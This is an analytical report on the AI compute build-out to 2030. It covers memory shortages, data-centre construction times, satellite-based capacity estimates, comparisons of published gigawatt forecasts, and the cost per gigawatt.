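Some companies, such as Cerebras and Groq, keep data in fast memory on the computing die. This avoids HBM but uses logic wafers, which are also scarce. Patel and Singh think the most promising near-term hardware is memory chips that do some of the arithmetic, though as a complement to existing chips. Memory makers also hope to build DRAM cells in vertical layers, but Patel expects this only at the end of the decade or early in the next, after manufacturers extensively refit their factories.

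Help may come sooner from China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, which had 9.5 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* puts CXMT's capacity at about 300,000 wafers a month, and planned factories could take it past 600,000. No Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. But if CXMT sells more ordinary memory to phone and PC makers, the Korean companies can use more of their wafers for HBM.

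### When relief might come

The published dates differ by about three years.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | HBM shortage continues through 2027 |
| International Energy Agency | 2026 | HBM shortage lasts at least until the end of 2027 |
| Samsung | July 2026 | Shortage worsens in 2027 and lasts through 2028 |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | Demand exceeds supply until 2030 |
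| TrendForce, base case | November 2026 | Ordinary DRAM prices fall from early 2028 |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | November 2026 | Ordinary DRAM prices fall from late 2027 |

The earlier dates are based mainly on when new factories will open. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building, and they started again some months after prices recovered. Patel says a factory takes two years to build, so there will be little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, makers can only increase output from the buildings they have or buy existing ones, as Micron did in Taiwan. The new factories will then need tools and time to reach good yields. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 billion bits a second per line, which Chiam and colleagues say is hard to achieve without rejecting too many stacks.

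SK Hynix expects demand to keep growing faster than these factories can increase output. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company will spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that one of SK Hynix's new plants, a $13 billion project, will not open until 2030. The overall Korean plan is to double capacity in five years, or about 15 per cent a year, which is slow compared with the growth in AI chips.

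TrendForce expects the opposite mostly because of demand. According to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：兩因素影響2028年DRAM合約價走跌風險升溫*, consumer electronics firms cannot pay more, Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders, and American policy on data centres may become stricter after the midterm elections. Nvidia may also lend less to neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips. If server shipments grow more slowly in 2028 while the new factories open, memory would become less scarce.

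Both forecasts deserve some suspicion. SK Hynix was negotiating long-term contracts, so it stood to gain if buyers expected a long shortage and accepted worse terms. The chairman of the PC maker Acer has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. TrendForce changed its outlook within weeks. On 6 November it expected price rises to accelerate in the next quarter, but by 18 November it expected them to slow. Its forecast also covers ordinary DRAM, so HBM could stay scarce for longer, although falling prices for ordinary DRAM would encourage makers to switch wafers to HBM.

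The most useful date for forecasting compute in 2030 is probably 2028, when factories begun in 2026 should be producing. Factories begun in 2027 could still contribute to chips finished in 2030. How much they contribute depends on how many the makers decide to build.

### Who bears the risk

In May 2026 SK Hynix's customers were offering to pay for production lines and EUV machines, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*. One proposal concerned the first phase of its factory complex at Yongin. The company was wary because such deals could tie it to particular buyers and oblige it to sell to them at lower prices. In any case, one source said, spare capacity was "essentially zero".

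Memory supply in 2026 was physically limited, since no amount of money could have produced much more that year. The limit for 2029 and 2030 is less physical. In June SK Hynix brought its schedule for the Yongin fab forward by 12 years (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*), so the original schedule must have reflected a judgement about demand more than the time needed to build.

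The makers also have plenty of cash. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three largest will generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83 trillion won in the third quarter, twice the minimum it plans to spend on capacity in the whole year. It plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that comes from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker.

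Memory makers want customers to commit to buying for years. Samsung is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung*. According to DonanımHaber's *Samsung'un bellek üretim kapasitesi 2029'a kadar doldu*, it had signed ten customers by November and was negotiating with ten more; some wanted terms running to 2031, and payment in advance was under discussion. SK Hynix has contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. In return, makers give up some of the profit from the shortage by accepting price caps in long-term contracts, which now cover nearly half of DRAM purchases. Like the binding orders for wafers, these contracts move part of the risk to the buyer. Makers would have little reason to seek this if construction time were the only limit on supply.

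Investors have begun to doubt that the buying will last. By late October, SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly on fears that AI spending would slow. In November, *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) described industry discussions about whether memory makers should financially support their AI customers, six months after customers had offered to finance the makers. SK Hynix's chairman has suggested renting memory to customers instead of selling it. Either arrangement would help a customer short of cash to keep ordering. But if that customer failed, the memory maker could lose both the money it was owed and the demand it had built its factory to meet.

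## How fast can data centres be built?

Chips cannot run until a building with enough power and cooling is ready. A gigawatt data centre takes one to 3.6 years to build, about as long as a chip factory, but it can open one building at a time.

### The stages of a large site

A developer needs land, permits and a source of power before the main work starts. In the United States, the permits usually cover the building, its water and its air pollution. Even a site on the grid normally needs an air permit, because its diesel backup generators pollute. Once the land, permits and power source are in place, builders put up the building shells and fit them out, and the chips arrive last.

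| Stage | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Air permit for gas generators | Can take a year or more |
| Power | 1–3 years for small generators at the site; up to 7 years for the grid in Northern Virginia |
| Ground work and shell | 13–17 months at two Google sites |
| Fitting out the interior, racks and network | About 5 months after the roof is on |
| Chips | About 6 months from order to delivery |

The shell figures come from Midlothian and Kansas City East, which opened in 2026. They took at least 18 and 22 months respectively, counting from the earliest construction work that Epoch AI dated until they began operating. The table subtracts five months from these times for fitting out.

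If the permit takes a year, the generators two years and the shell 15 months, completing all the stages one after another would take more than five years. A developer that orders generators at the start and chips during construction can cut this to 32 months, the time needed for the permit, the shell and the fitting-out. If it already has the permit when it commits the money, the shell and fitting-out take 20 months, so the opening date depends on the generators, which take two years.

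Transformers and turbines are the scarcest equipment, as described earlier, but labour could also run short. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* puts the workforce at OpenAI's Abilene site at about 6,000, or 5,000 per gigawatt. If every site needed as many people per gigawatt for two years, the roughly 16 GW that the world is adding each year would require 160,000 workers. If the current trend continues, additions will reach 168 GW in 2030 and would require 1.7 million workers. That estimate is probably too high, since few sites need their largest workforce for the whole two years, but a tenfold increase in four years would be hard in trades that take years to learn.

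### Measuring sites from above

Companies seldom publish how much capacity they have running, so Epoch AI estimates it from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers recognise an AI data centre by the cooling equipment outside, the rows of backup generators and the substation. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate from manufacturers' specifications how much heat each unit can remove, and calculate

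$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{number of units} \times \text{capacity per unit}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, and the water flow in a permit document works out at about 212.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. It once wrongly estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard building is also hard to assess because it has no visible fans to count. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail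 how to read the images, which makes the results harder for others to check.

The database had 13 American sites in November 2025. It now has 99 sites, mostly in the United States, with 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW in total. Much of that increase comes from newly found sites rather than newly built ones. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Dividing 20.4 GW by the ends of that interval gives a world total of 26 to 68 GW, so the 45 GW used earlier is only a central guess. Most of the missing capacity is probably in sites below 100 MW and outside the United States.

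### The records for a single site

The largest data centres are the hardest to miss, so record figures for a single site are more reliable than totals across all sites. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, while the record for IT power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every ten months. The ratio of these growth rates is about 1.4, which matches the yearly improvement in computation per watt.

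xAI's Colossus 2 held both records in December 2026, with 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. That is almost exactly where the computing trend, which Epoch AI fitted in June, would put the record. It is about a tenth below the power trend.

The sites due in 2028 are further behind the trend. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2.263 gigawatts that May, about half of what the power trend would require. The trend implies a 5-gigawatt site in 2028, but none is under construction. Epoch AI fitted a trend line whose slope could change to the past and projected records together, and growth fell from 2.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year where the projections began. It called this weak evidence of a slowdown. The past trend rests on only six records, two of them set when Amazon's New Carlisle campus exceeded its own previous record.

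Projections may also be too low, because Epoch AI adds a planned site only once construction has started. Colossus 2 took about 16 months to pass a gigawatt, so a site not yet under construction in December 2026 could still set a record in spring 2028.

Computing capacity may hold up better than power because the new sites will have newer chips. In June Epoch AI expected the record to come just within the trend's margin of error around the end of 2027, when Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, about 30 per cent below the trend line.

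### Announced and actual dates

xAI says that it built the first Colossus in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92, a claim that the investment firm BOND repeats in its slides. The first part fits Epoch AI's timeline, which has 100,000 H100-equivalents running at the start of September 2024. The second 100,000 appear in mid-February 2025, eleven weeks later than xAI's figure implies. Epoch AI's dates can be three months out, and xAI may have counted chips before it had the power to run them all. The 122 days are also a poor guide to other sites, because xAI moved into a disused factory and did not have to build a shell.

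The expected date for Meta's Hyperion site, by contrast, has moved earlier. In 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to have a cluster of more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work started. Epoch now expects 1.6 GW in 2028. The site still had no computing capacity in 2026, so Meta has yet to show that it can meet the earlier date.

A fairer test compares forecasts for several sites with what happened. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total power in 2026. Total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, so the later estimates of IT power show roughly when each site passed 1 GW.

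| Site | Forecast for 1 GW in total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.8–0.9 GW in December |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.8–0.95 GW in December |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | By early November 2026 |

None of the five sites met its date. Three were between two and four months late, and Prometheus was at least half a year late. Fairwater Atlanta may simply be smaller than Epoch AI first thought. Dating errors could explain a delay of a few months at one site, but they are a less likely explanation for five misses in the same direction.

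Other sites show similar delays, with at least one exception. Epoch AI's forecast for finishing Fairwater in Wisconsin has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft paused work on the site's second phase in January 2025. Between June and September 2026, Epoch AI also moved its date for the opening of Goodnight, a Google site in Texas, from June to December. But it dated an expansion at Google's New Albany site in Ohio to August 2026, four months earlier than it had forecast in June.

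NYU DRI warned that nearly half of the American capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Delays were even more common at the five largest sites, but they mostly lasted months, and none of the five was cancelled. These sites are not typical, because they had land, power and rich owners before Epoch AI began to follow them, and its database excludes projects cancelled before anyone clears the ground. Cancellations are therefore likely to be much more common among proposed sites than among those under construction.

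### Local opposition

Opponents have the most influence before construction starts. Loudoun County's pause covers new applications, so it mainly affects sites that would have opened in 2028 or later. The Texas halt was unusual because it also applied to nearly finished sites.

Large developers have often found ways round local obstacles. When the utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting data centres, Meta got approval for a 400-megawatt gas plant beside its Prometheus site. Meta soon raised the plant's planned capacity to 700 megawatts, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. It had also put some of its chips at Prometheus in tents to save construction time. xAI had 200 megawatts running at Colossus 2 six months after acquiring the site, CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reported, but its power plant in Mississippi drew environmental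 and regulatory objections.

Moving projects elsewhere takes time and money, and developers can do it only while other sites are available. A year's pause in one county hardly changes the total for 2030. But if many states followed New York and Texas in 2027, developers would lose sites they could otherwise have finished by 2030.

### Why longer waits might slow growth

In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that compute would soon grow more slowly because each increase in scale takes longer than the last. A lab can rent a few thousand chips within days, but much larger increases require new buildings, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories.

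| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

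On these estimates, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

A delay of five years is surprisingly long, because growing from $15 billion to a trillion is less than a hundredfold increase and should add under two years to the lead time. The figure makes sense if each yearly step has to wait for the one before. A 2.2-fold step adds about 0.34 years to the lead time, and OpenAI needs a little over five steps, so the extra waits come to

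$$0.34 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) \approx 5\ \text{years}$$

If OpenAI started each project before finishing the last, the waits would overlap and the delay would be less than two years. The argument therefore depends on whether investors insist on seeing results before they pay for the next project.

Epoch AI expected investors to scale up perhaps tenfold at a time and check the returns before going on, because nobody knows what a much larger investment will earn. The second phase of the first Colossus needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousand times as much compute would cost around $10 trillion. An economic model called GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI at once, a result that Epoch AI itself considers dubious. When Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in 2024, investors and chipmakers did not believe him.

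The longer data centres take to build, the more money a company must commit to new projects before it sees the results of earlier ones. Suppose a company increases its spending 2.2-fold a year. If projects take one year, then for every dollar it spent in the latest year whose results it can see, it has already committed another $2.20. If they take two years, it has committed $7, and if they take three, nearly $18.

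### Testing the argument against 2026

xAI's two sites fit the rule about lead times remarkably well. The first Colossus reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in four months. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million about 16 months after work began, so eleven times as much compute took a year longer. This is only one company, and the first site had the advantage of an existing building.

The longer wait did not slow xAI's growth. The company began work on Colossus 2 in February 2025, within two weeks of the date Epoch AI gives for the doubling of the first site, without waiting to see what that site would earn. Other companies have behaved in much the same way, and the computing power of chips sold has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

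Building in phases also weakens the argument. New Carlisle had 398 megawatts in June 2025, 626 in December and 910 the following March. Amazon could see how customers used the first buildings while it worked on the later ones, and it could have stopped between phases. Epoch AI allowed for this when it chose the low end of its range for very large sites. It also noted that a developer may want to learn from the first building before starting the next, which would bring back some of the delay.

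Developers can also delay committing most of the money. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT capacity costs $38 billion, including $12 billion for the land, the building and its equipment and $26 billion for servers and networks. If chips take six months to arrive, a company can start a two-year project with about a third of the money and commit the rest eighteen months later. In a shortage it must order sooner, because TSMC and the memory makers want firm orders early. Ordering in advance shortens construction but brings back the risk that the essay described.

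By late 2026, lead times had lengthened without slowing the industry. That does not refute the essay, which was about a lab's total compute and covered the period to 2035. Epoch AI also acknowledged that a tenfold increase might add only four months, which would cut the five-year delay to less than two years even if each step had to wait for the previous one. The smaller power records projected for 2028 could mean that developers are becoming more cautious, or that Epoch AI has not yet found the sites that will break them.

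The argument applies more strongly to chip factories. American ones built between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years, not counting permits, and a chipmaker can't test demand by selling wafers from a half-finished factory. To have capacity in 2030, a chipmaker has to commit by about 2027, whereas a data-centre developer with land and power can still decide in 2028, after seeing another year of AI revenue.

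## How far apart are the forecasts of total compute in 2030?

Published forecasts of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2030 range from about 60 to 435 GW. Some of that range reflects disagreement about how fast the industry can build. The rest comes from differences in what the forecasters counted and how much starting capacity they assumed.

### What each forecast counts

McKinsey's *The cost of compute* forecasts demand for 156 GW of AI capacity by 2030. Of this, 125 GW would be new since 2025, which implies that 31 GW existed in 2025. Its slower scenario adds 78 GW, for a total of 109 GW, and its faster scenario adds 205 GW, for a total of 236 GW. A chart in McKinsey's *Data center demands* also covers ordinary computing and shows all data centres growing from 82 to 219 GW. It puts AI at 44 GW in 2025, which is inconsistent with the 31 GW implied by *The cost of compute*.

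Bain (2025) gives 200 GW for "total global compute requirements" in an article about AI, without saying whether this includes ordinary data centres. It also says another 100 GW of compute is needed. If that figure is worldwide, about 100 GW already existed, which is much closer to McKinsey's 82 GW for all data centres than to any figure for AI alone.

In its 2026 outlook, the International Energy Agency expects total data centre capacity to grow from 120 GW today to 240 GW by 2030, with AI accounting for three quarters of the growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. That would add 90 GW to the about 45 GW that AI has now, for a total of 135 GW.

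The data centre research firm Structure Research expects "AI-focused" capacity to rise from 2.3 to 150 GW, according to Data Centre & Network News (*AI data centre capacity to surge from 2.3GW to 150GW*). Colossus 2 alone has more than half of that 2.3 GW, so the firm must define AI-focused capacity far more narrowly than Epoch AI does, and the 66-fold growth means little.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends past trends, assuming that investment keeps growing. It expected the installed capacity of leading AI chips to grow 2.3-fold a year and AI's electricity use to grow 1.6-fold a year, with the latter reaching 1.2 per cent of the world's electricity. The world uses roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so that share would be an average of about 41 GW, which is equivalent to about 60 GW of capacity running at 70 per cent load.

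The highest figures come from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, and from Europe 2031, which built on the group's work. Dean (2025) set out the AI Futures method in *Compute Forecast* and published results up to 2027. Europe 2031 reports that the same forecast reaches 435 GW by 2030.

| Forecast | Made | Counts | Figure | Method | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
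| AI Futures | April 2025 | AI | 435 GW by 2030 | Chip output and efficiency | Packaging and memory, then wafers |
| AI Futures update, in a draft of Europe 2031 | 2026 | AI | 300 GW by 2030 | Chip supply chain | Probably EUV machines |
| Europe 2031 | June 2026 | AI | 373 GW by 2031 | Slowing growth curve | EUV machines |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | AI | About 60 GW, converted from electricity use | Trends extended | None before 2030 |
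| McKinsey | 2025 | AI | 156 GW by 2030 | Demand scenarios | Demand itself |
| Structure Research | July 2026 | "AI-focused" | 150 GW by 2030 | Company by company | Power |
| IEA | 2026 | AI | About 135 GW by 2030 | Energy scenario | Packaging, memory, power equipment |
| Bain | 2025 | Probably all | 200 GW by 2030 | Demand projection | Electricity |
| McKinsey | 2025 | All | 219 GW by 2030 | Demand scenarios | Demand itself |
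| IEA | 2026 | All | 240 GW by 2030 | Energy scenario | Packaging, memory, power equipment |

### The AI Futures forecast, from chips to gigawatts

Dean multiplied the growth in chip production by the improvement in the chips. Because chips differ in size, he measured production by silicon area, using the H100 as the unit.

He assumed that performance per unit of chip area would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, Epoch AI's historical trend, and checked this against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to do six times as many operations as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times as many operations per unit of area after three years, which matches the trend (1.35³ ≈ 2.5).

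For production he looked for the scarcest part. He thought packaging and high-bandwidth memory could each double every year, faster than the makers planned, but lowered this by a factor of 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and taller memory stacks are harder to make. That left growth of about 1.65 times a year, and the computing power of new chips would grow by

$$1.35 \times 1.65 \approx 2.2$$

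times a year. Dean then added each year's chips to the stock, assumed that a chip lasts about four years, and multiplied by the power needed for each H100-equivalent.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made, in H100-sized units | 9 million | 16 million | 25 million |
| Performance per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chips made, in H100-equivalents | 11 million | 25 million | 60 million |
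| Stock at year-end, in H100-equivalents | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Power for the whole stock | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

Europe 2031 says that this forecast does not depend on AI Futures' predictions about AI progress. That is nearly true, but Dean raised the performance figure for 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 because he expected AI to be helping design chips by then. This change adds about 9 per cent to that year's output.

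Dean's estimate of the stock for 2025 was good. Epoch AI's first count, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* in January 2026, was a little over 15 million H100 equivalents, and its later estimate is 20 million. Dean's power figure was only half of Epoch AI's 30 GW. He allowed 1,000 watts for an H100 with its share of the data centre, while Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 gives 1,750 watts. The world will reach Dean's 62 GW by the end of 2027 even if it adds only 16 GW that year, as it did in 2026. RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025) had a similar total for 2027, 68 GW, and also started too low. RAND expected AI to need 10 GW of new capacity in 2025, but AI added about 18 GW.

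Dean also thought a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028. He estimated that AI had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm wafers in 2023. Two doublings would make that 12 per cent in 2025, the same share that Epoch AI later found. He did not foresee that chip designers would all move to 3 nm at the same time, which made wafers run short in 2026.

Dean's figure of 435 GW is hard to derive from his text. He expected wafer shortages to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. His assumptions about performance and power efficiency imply that each H100-sized unit would draw about 1.3 kilowatts in 2027 and 7 per cent more each year after that. Extending his table with these assumptions gives about 245 GW at the end of 2030, even if no chips are retired. If production instead keeps growing 1.65 times a year, the total is about 405 GW. The 435 GW figure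 therefore seems to leave out most of the slowdown he described.

### Europe 2031's slowing curve

Europe 2031 starts from 30 GW of AI capacity at the beginning of 2026. It says annual growth has slowed from a factor of 3.4 to about 2.2, and it forecasts that bottlenecks such as EUV machines will reduce this to 1.25 by 2031. The total would then be 373 GW.

An earlier draft of Europe 2031 explains where the number comes from. AI Futures had lowered its own forecast to 300 GW by 2030 and planned to publish it with a new scenario. Europe 2031 extended the new forecast by one year with a logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling *K*:

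$$C(t) = \frac{K}{1 + A e^{-rt}}$$

Here *C* is capacity after *t* years, and *A* and *r* determine when and how sharply the growth slows. The final version of the page refers only to AI Futures' "forthcoming work" and omits the 300 GW figure.

A logistic curve through 30, 300 and 373 GW levels off at about 460 GW. If each figure refers to the start of the year, the curve gives the following values.

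| Start of year | Capacity | Growth over the year before | Added in the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 GW | – | – |
| 2027 | 63 GW | 2.1 times | 33 GW |
| 2028 | 122 GW | 1.9 times | 59 GW |
| 2029 | 208 GW | 1.7 times | 86 GW |
| 2030 | 300 GW | 1.4 times | 92 GW |
| 2031 | 373 GW | 1.2 times | 73 GW |

These growth rates are close to those in Europe 2031. If 300 and 373 GW were year-end figures instead, growth in the first year would be only 1.8 times. Europe 2031's figure for the end of 2030 is therefore probably 373 GW, but it could be 300 GW.

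In Europe 2031, the yearly increase in total compute falls from 92 GW to 73 GW in 2030, which is odd if the limit is a shortage of EUV machines. Such a shortage restricts how much capacity chipmakers can add each year, but ASML keeps delivering machines, so additions should keep rising, if slowly. Retirements could explain the fall. If chips last four years, most of the 33 GW added in 2026 would retire in 2030, and chipmakers would have to supply about 106 GW for the total to rise by 73 GW. Weaker demand or a shortage of money would also reduce the yearly increase, but Europe 2031 gives neither as a reason.

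To test its forecast, Europe 2031 calculates how much AI capacity the world's EUV machines could produce, using Patel's estimates. It gets 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. His figures reproduce this range if chipmakers start with 250 to 300 machines, receive 70 more in 2026, 80 in 2027 and a number rising to 100 by 2030, and work for six years, to the end of 2031. The machines would then work for a combined 2,730 to 3,030 years, and at 3.5 machines for each gigawatt a year,

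$$\frac{2{,}730}{3.5} = 780\ \text{GW} \qquad \frac{3{,}030}{3.5} \approx 866\ \text{GW}$$

Europe 2031 assumes that AI gets half of this output, 390 to 430 GW, and concludes that 373 GW is feasible. Only 343 GW of that would have to be new, because 30 GW already existed. But if the industry has to reach 373 GW by the start of 2031, it has five years of production rather than six. Half of the output would then be 290 to 330 GW, less than the 343 GW needed.

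AI may also get less than half of EUV capacity. Enverus, an energy research company, estimates that AI used 20 to 25 per cent of it in 2025 and will use about 30 per cent in 2030. It expects AI chip production of 25 GW a year by then, with a range of 18 to 35. That seems to be the power of the chips alone, since its figure of 1.2 GW for 2023 is close to what Dean's 2 million H100-equivalents would draw at 700 watts each. With Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5, 25 GW of chips would need about 63 GW of data centres, somewhat less than Europe 2031 forecasts the world will add in 2030. But Patel's assumption about the speed of EUV machines is probably too low, as discussed earlier, which would make that forecast easier to meet.

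AI Futures has since published another scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* recommends what governments should do and does not forecast what companies will build. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The cut from 435 to 300 GW may be larger than it looks. Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's method for its starting point. For a 1,000-watt chip of the kind sold in 2025 and 2026, that method gives about 1.4 times as much power as Dean allowed. If that gap persisted, 435 GW by Dean's method would be about 600 GW by Epoch AI's.

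### Why the totals differ

McKinsey's and Epoch AI's forecasts are both well below the one in Europe 2031, for different reasons. McKinsey's implies 31 GW in 2025, close to the actual 30 GW at the end of that year, but McKinsey expected growth of only about 38 per cent a year, and capacity grew by roughly half in 2026. Epoch AI expected growth of 60 per cent a year, but its forecast of about 60 GW in 2030 implies only about 6 GW in 2025. Growth of 60 per cent a year from the actual 30 GW would lead to 315 GW in 2030.

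The forecasts also differ in how much faster the industry would have to build. The world should have about 46 GW by the end of 2026, including 16 GW added that year. If it kept adding 16 GW a year, it would have 110 GW at the end of 2030, about the same as in McKinsey's slowest scenario. It would have to add an average of about 28 GW a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach McKinsey's main figure of 156 GW. Reaching 300 GW would require adding 64 GW a year, and reaching 435 GW would require about 97 GW a year, six times as much as in 2026.

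McKinsey and Bain estimate how much capacity customers would want, while AI Futures and Europe 2031 estimate how much factories could supply. If both kinds of estimate were right, the industry would build only what customers wanted, and chips would be plentiful by 2030. But in 2026, suppliers of memory and 3 nm wafers could not meet demand, which suggests the 2025 demand forecasts were too low, at least for the next few years.

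The same difference appears in figures for the United States. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* modelled generative AI on the spread of earlier technologies and projected that it would add at most 83.7 GW to the American grid by 2030. Europe 2031 puts a little under 70 per cent of the world total, or about 255 GW, in the United States. AI Futures' updated forecast has a smaller world total but puts 84 per cent of it in the United States, which gives about the same American figure.

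Forecasters who agree on the number of chips can still disagree about power, because they have to assume how quickly chips will become more efficient. Dean assumed that computation per watt would rise by a factor of 1.26 a year, but recent chips have improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Over five years, the slower rate implies 1.7 times as much power for the same amount of computation. Chinese chips are less efficient, so China has 11.5 per cent of the world's AI capacity in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents.

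Forecasts of electricity use also depend on how heavily data centres are assumed to be used. The IEA expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is an average of 114 GW, less than half of the 240 GW of capacity it expects. At the 70 per cent load that EPRI assumes for AI, 163 GW of capacity would use the same amount of electricity. The IEA has also lowered its outlook to allow for shortages. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that investment in relieving them could raise demand after 2030.

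### Shared inputs

Europe 2031's figure of 373 GW extends AI Futures' 300 GW by a year, so the two amount to one forecast. The EUV calculation does not independently confirm them, because it uses Patel's numbers and Europe 2031 already adjusts its curve for the EUV shortage he predicts.

Most of the forecasters also rely on Epoch AI. Dean took his trends in chip performance and power efficiency from it, and Europe 2031 used its figures for starting capacity and China's present share. Bain used Epoch AI's data to chart the growth in demand for compute, and EPRI wrote its forecast with Epoch AI. In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues started with Epoch AI's count of 20 million chips, doubled it about every nine months and got roughly 200 million by the end of 2028. They treated the count as current in August 2026, but it was for the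 end of 2025. Four doublings between then and the end of 2028 would give 320 million.

Even the figure of 30 GW has less support than it seems to. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford University's AI Index found 29.6 GW of AI data centres in late 2025, with the chips using 11.8 GW. Multiplying 11.8 by Epoch AI's factor of 2.5 gives 29.5, so Stanford probably used Epoch AI's data and method. The factor includes 40 per cent for cooling and losses, twice what Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. If every site had the lower overhead, the total would be about 25 GW, and any forecast that applies growth rates to the starting figure would fall by about a seventh.

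The IEA's satellite survey is a better check. It put 93 AI sites at 17 GW in September 2026, close to the 19.6 GW that Epoch AI estimated for 96 sites two months later. But Epoch AI thinks its database covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and forecasters still depend on its estimates of chip sales for the rest.

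## What would the forecast build-out cost?

Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW. Growing to that from 30 GW would cost about $17 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt. Most published estimates are between $30 billion and $60 billion per gigawatt. They vary partly because some are per gigawatt of IT capacity and others per gigawatt of total power.

### The price of one gigawatt

The brokerage Bernstein put the cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity at about $35 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein based its estimate on one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the rack's share of the building, power and cooling. The main AI chips account for 39 per cent of the total, or about $14 billion. Networking accounts for another 13 per cent, and ordinary processors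 and storage together for 4 or 5 per cent. Nvidia's gross profit makes up about 29 per cent of the total. Bernstein calculated that using racks built around other companies' custom chips, which carry lower margins, would make the whole site 19 per cent cheaper.

At $5.9 million a rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, so a gigawatt provides 169 kilowatts for each. By the factors given at the start, a rack of 72 chips at 1,000 watts draws about 126 kilowatts of IT power, or 176 kilowatts with cooling and losses. Bernstein therefore seems to be pricing a gigawatt of total power. A gigawatt of IT power would supply more of the same racks, which would raise the cost to about $47 billion.

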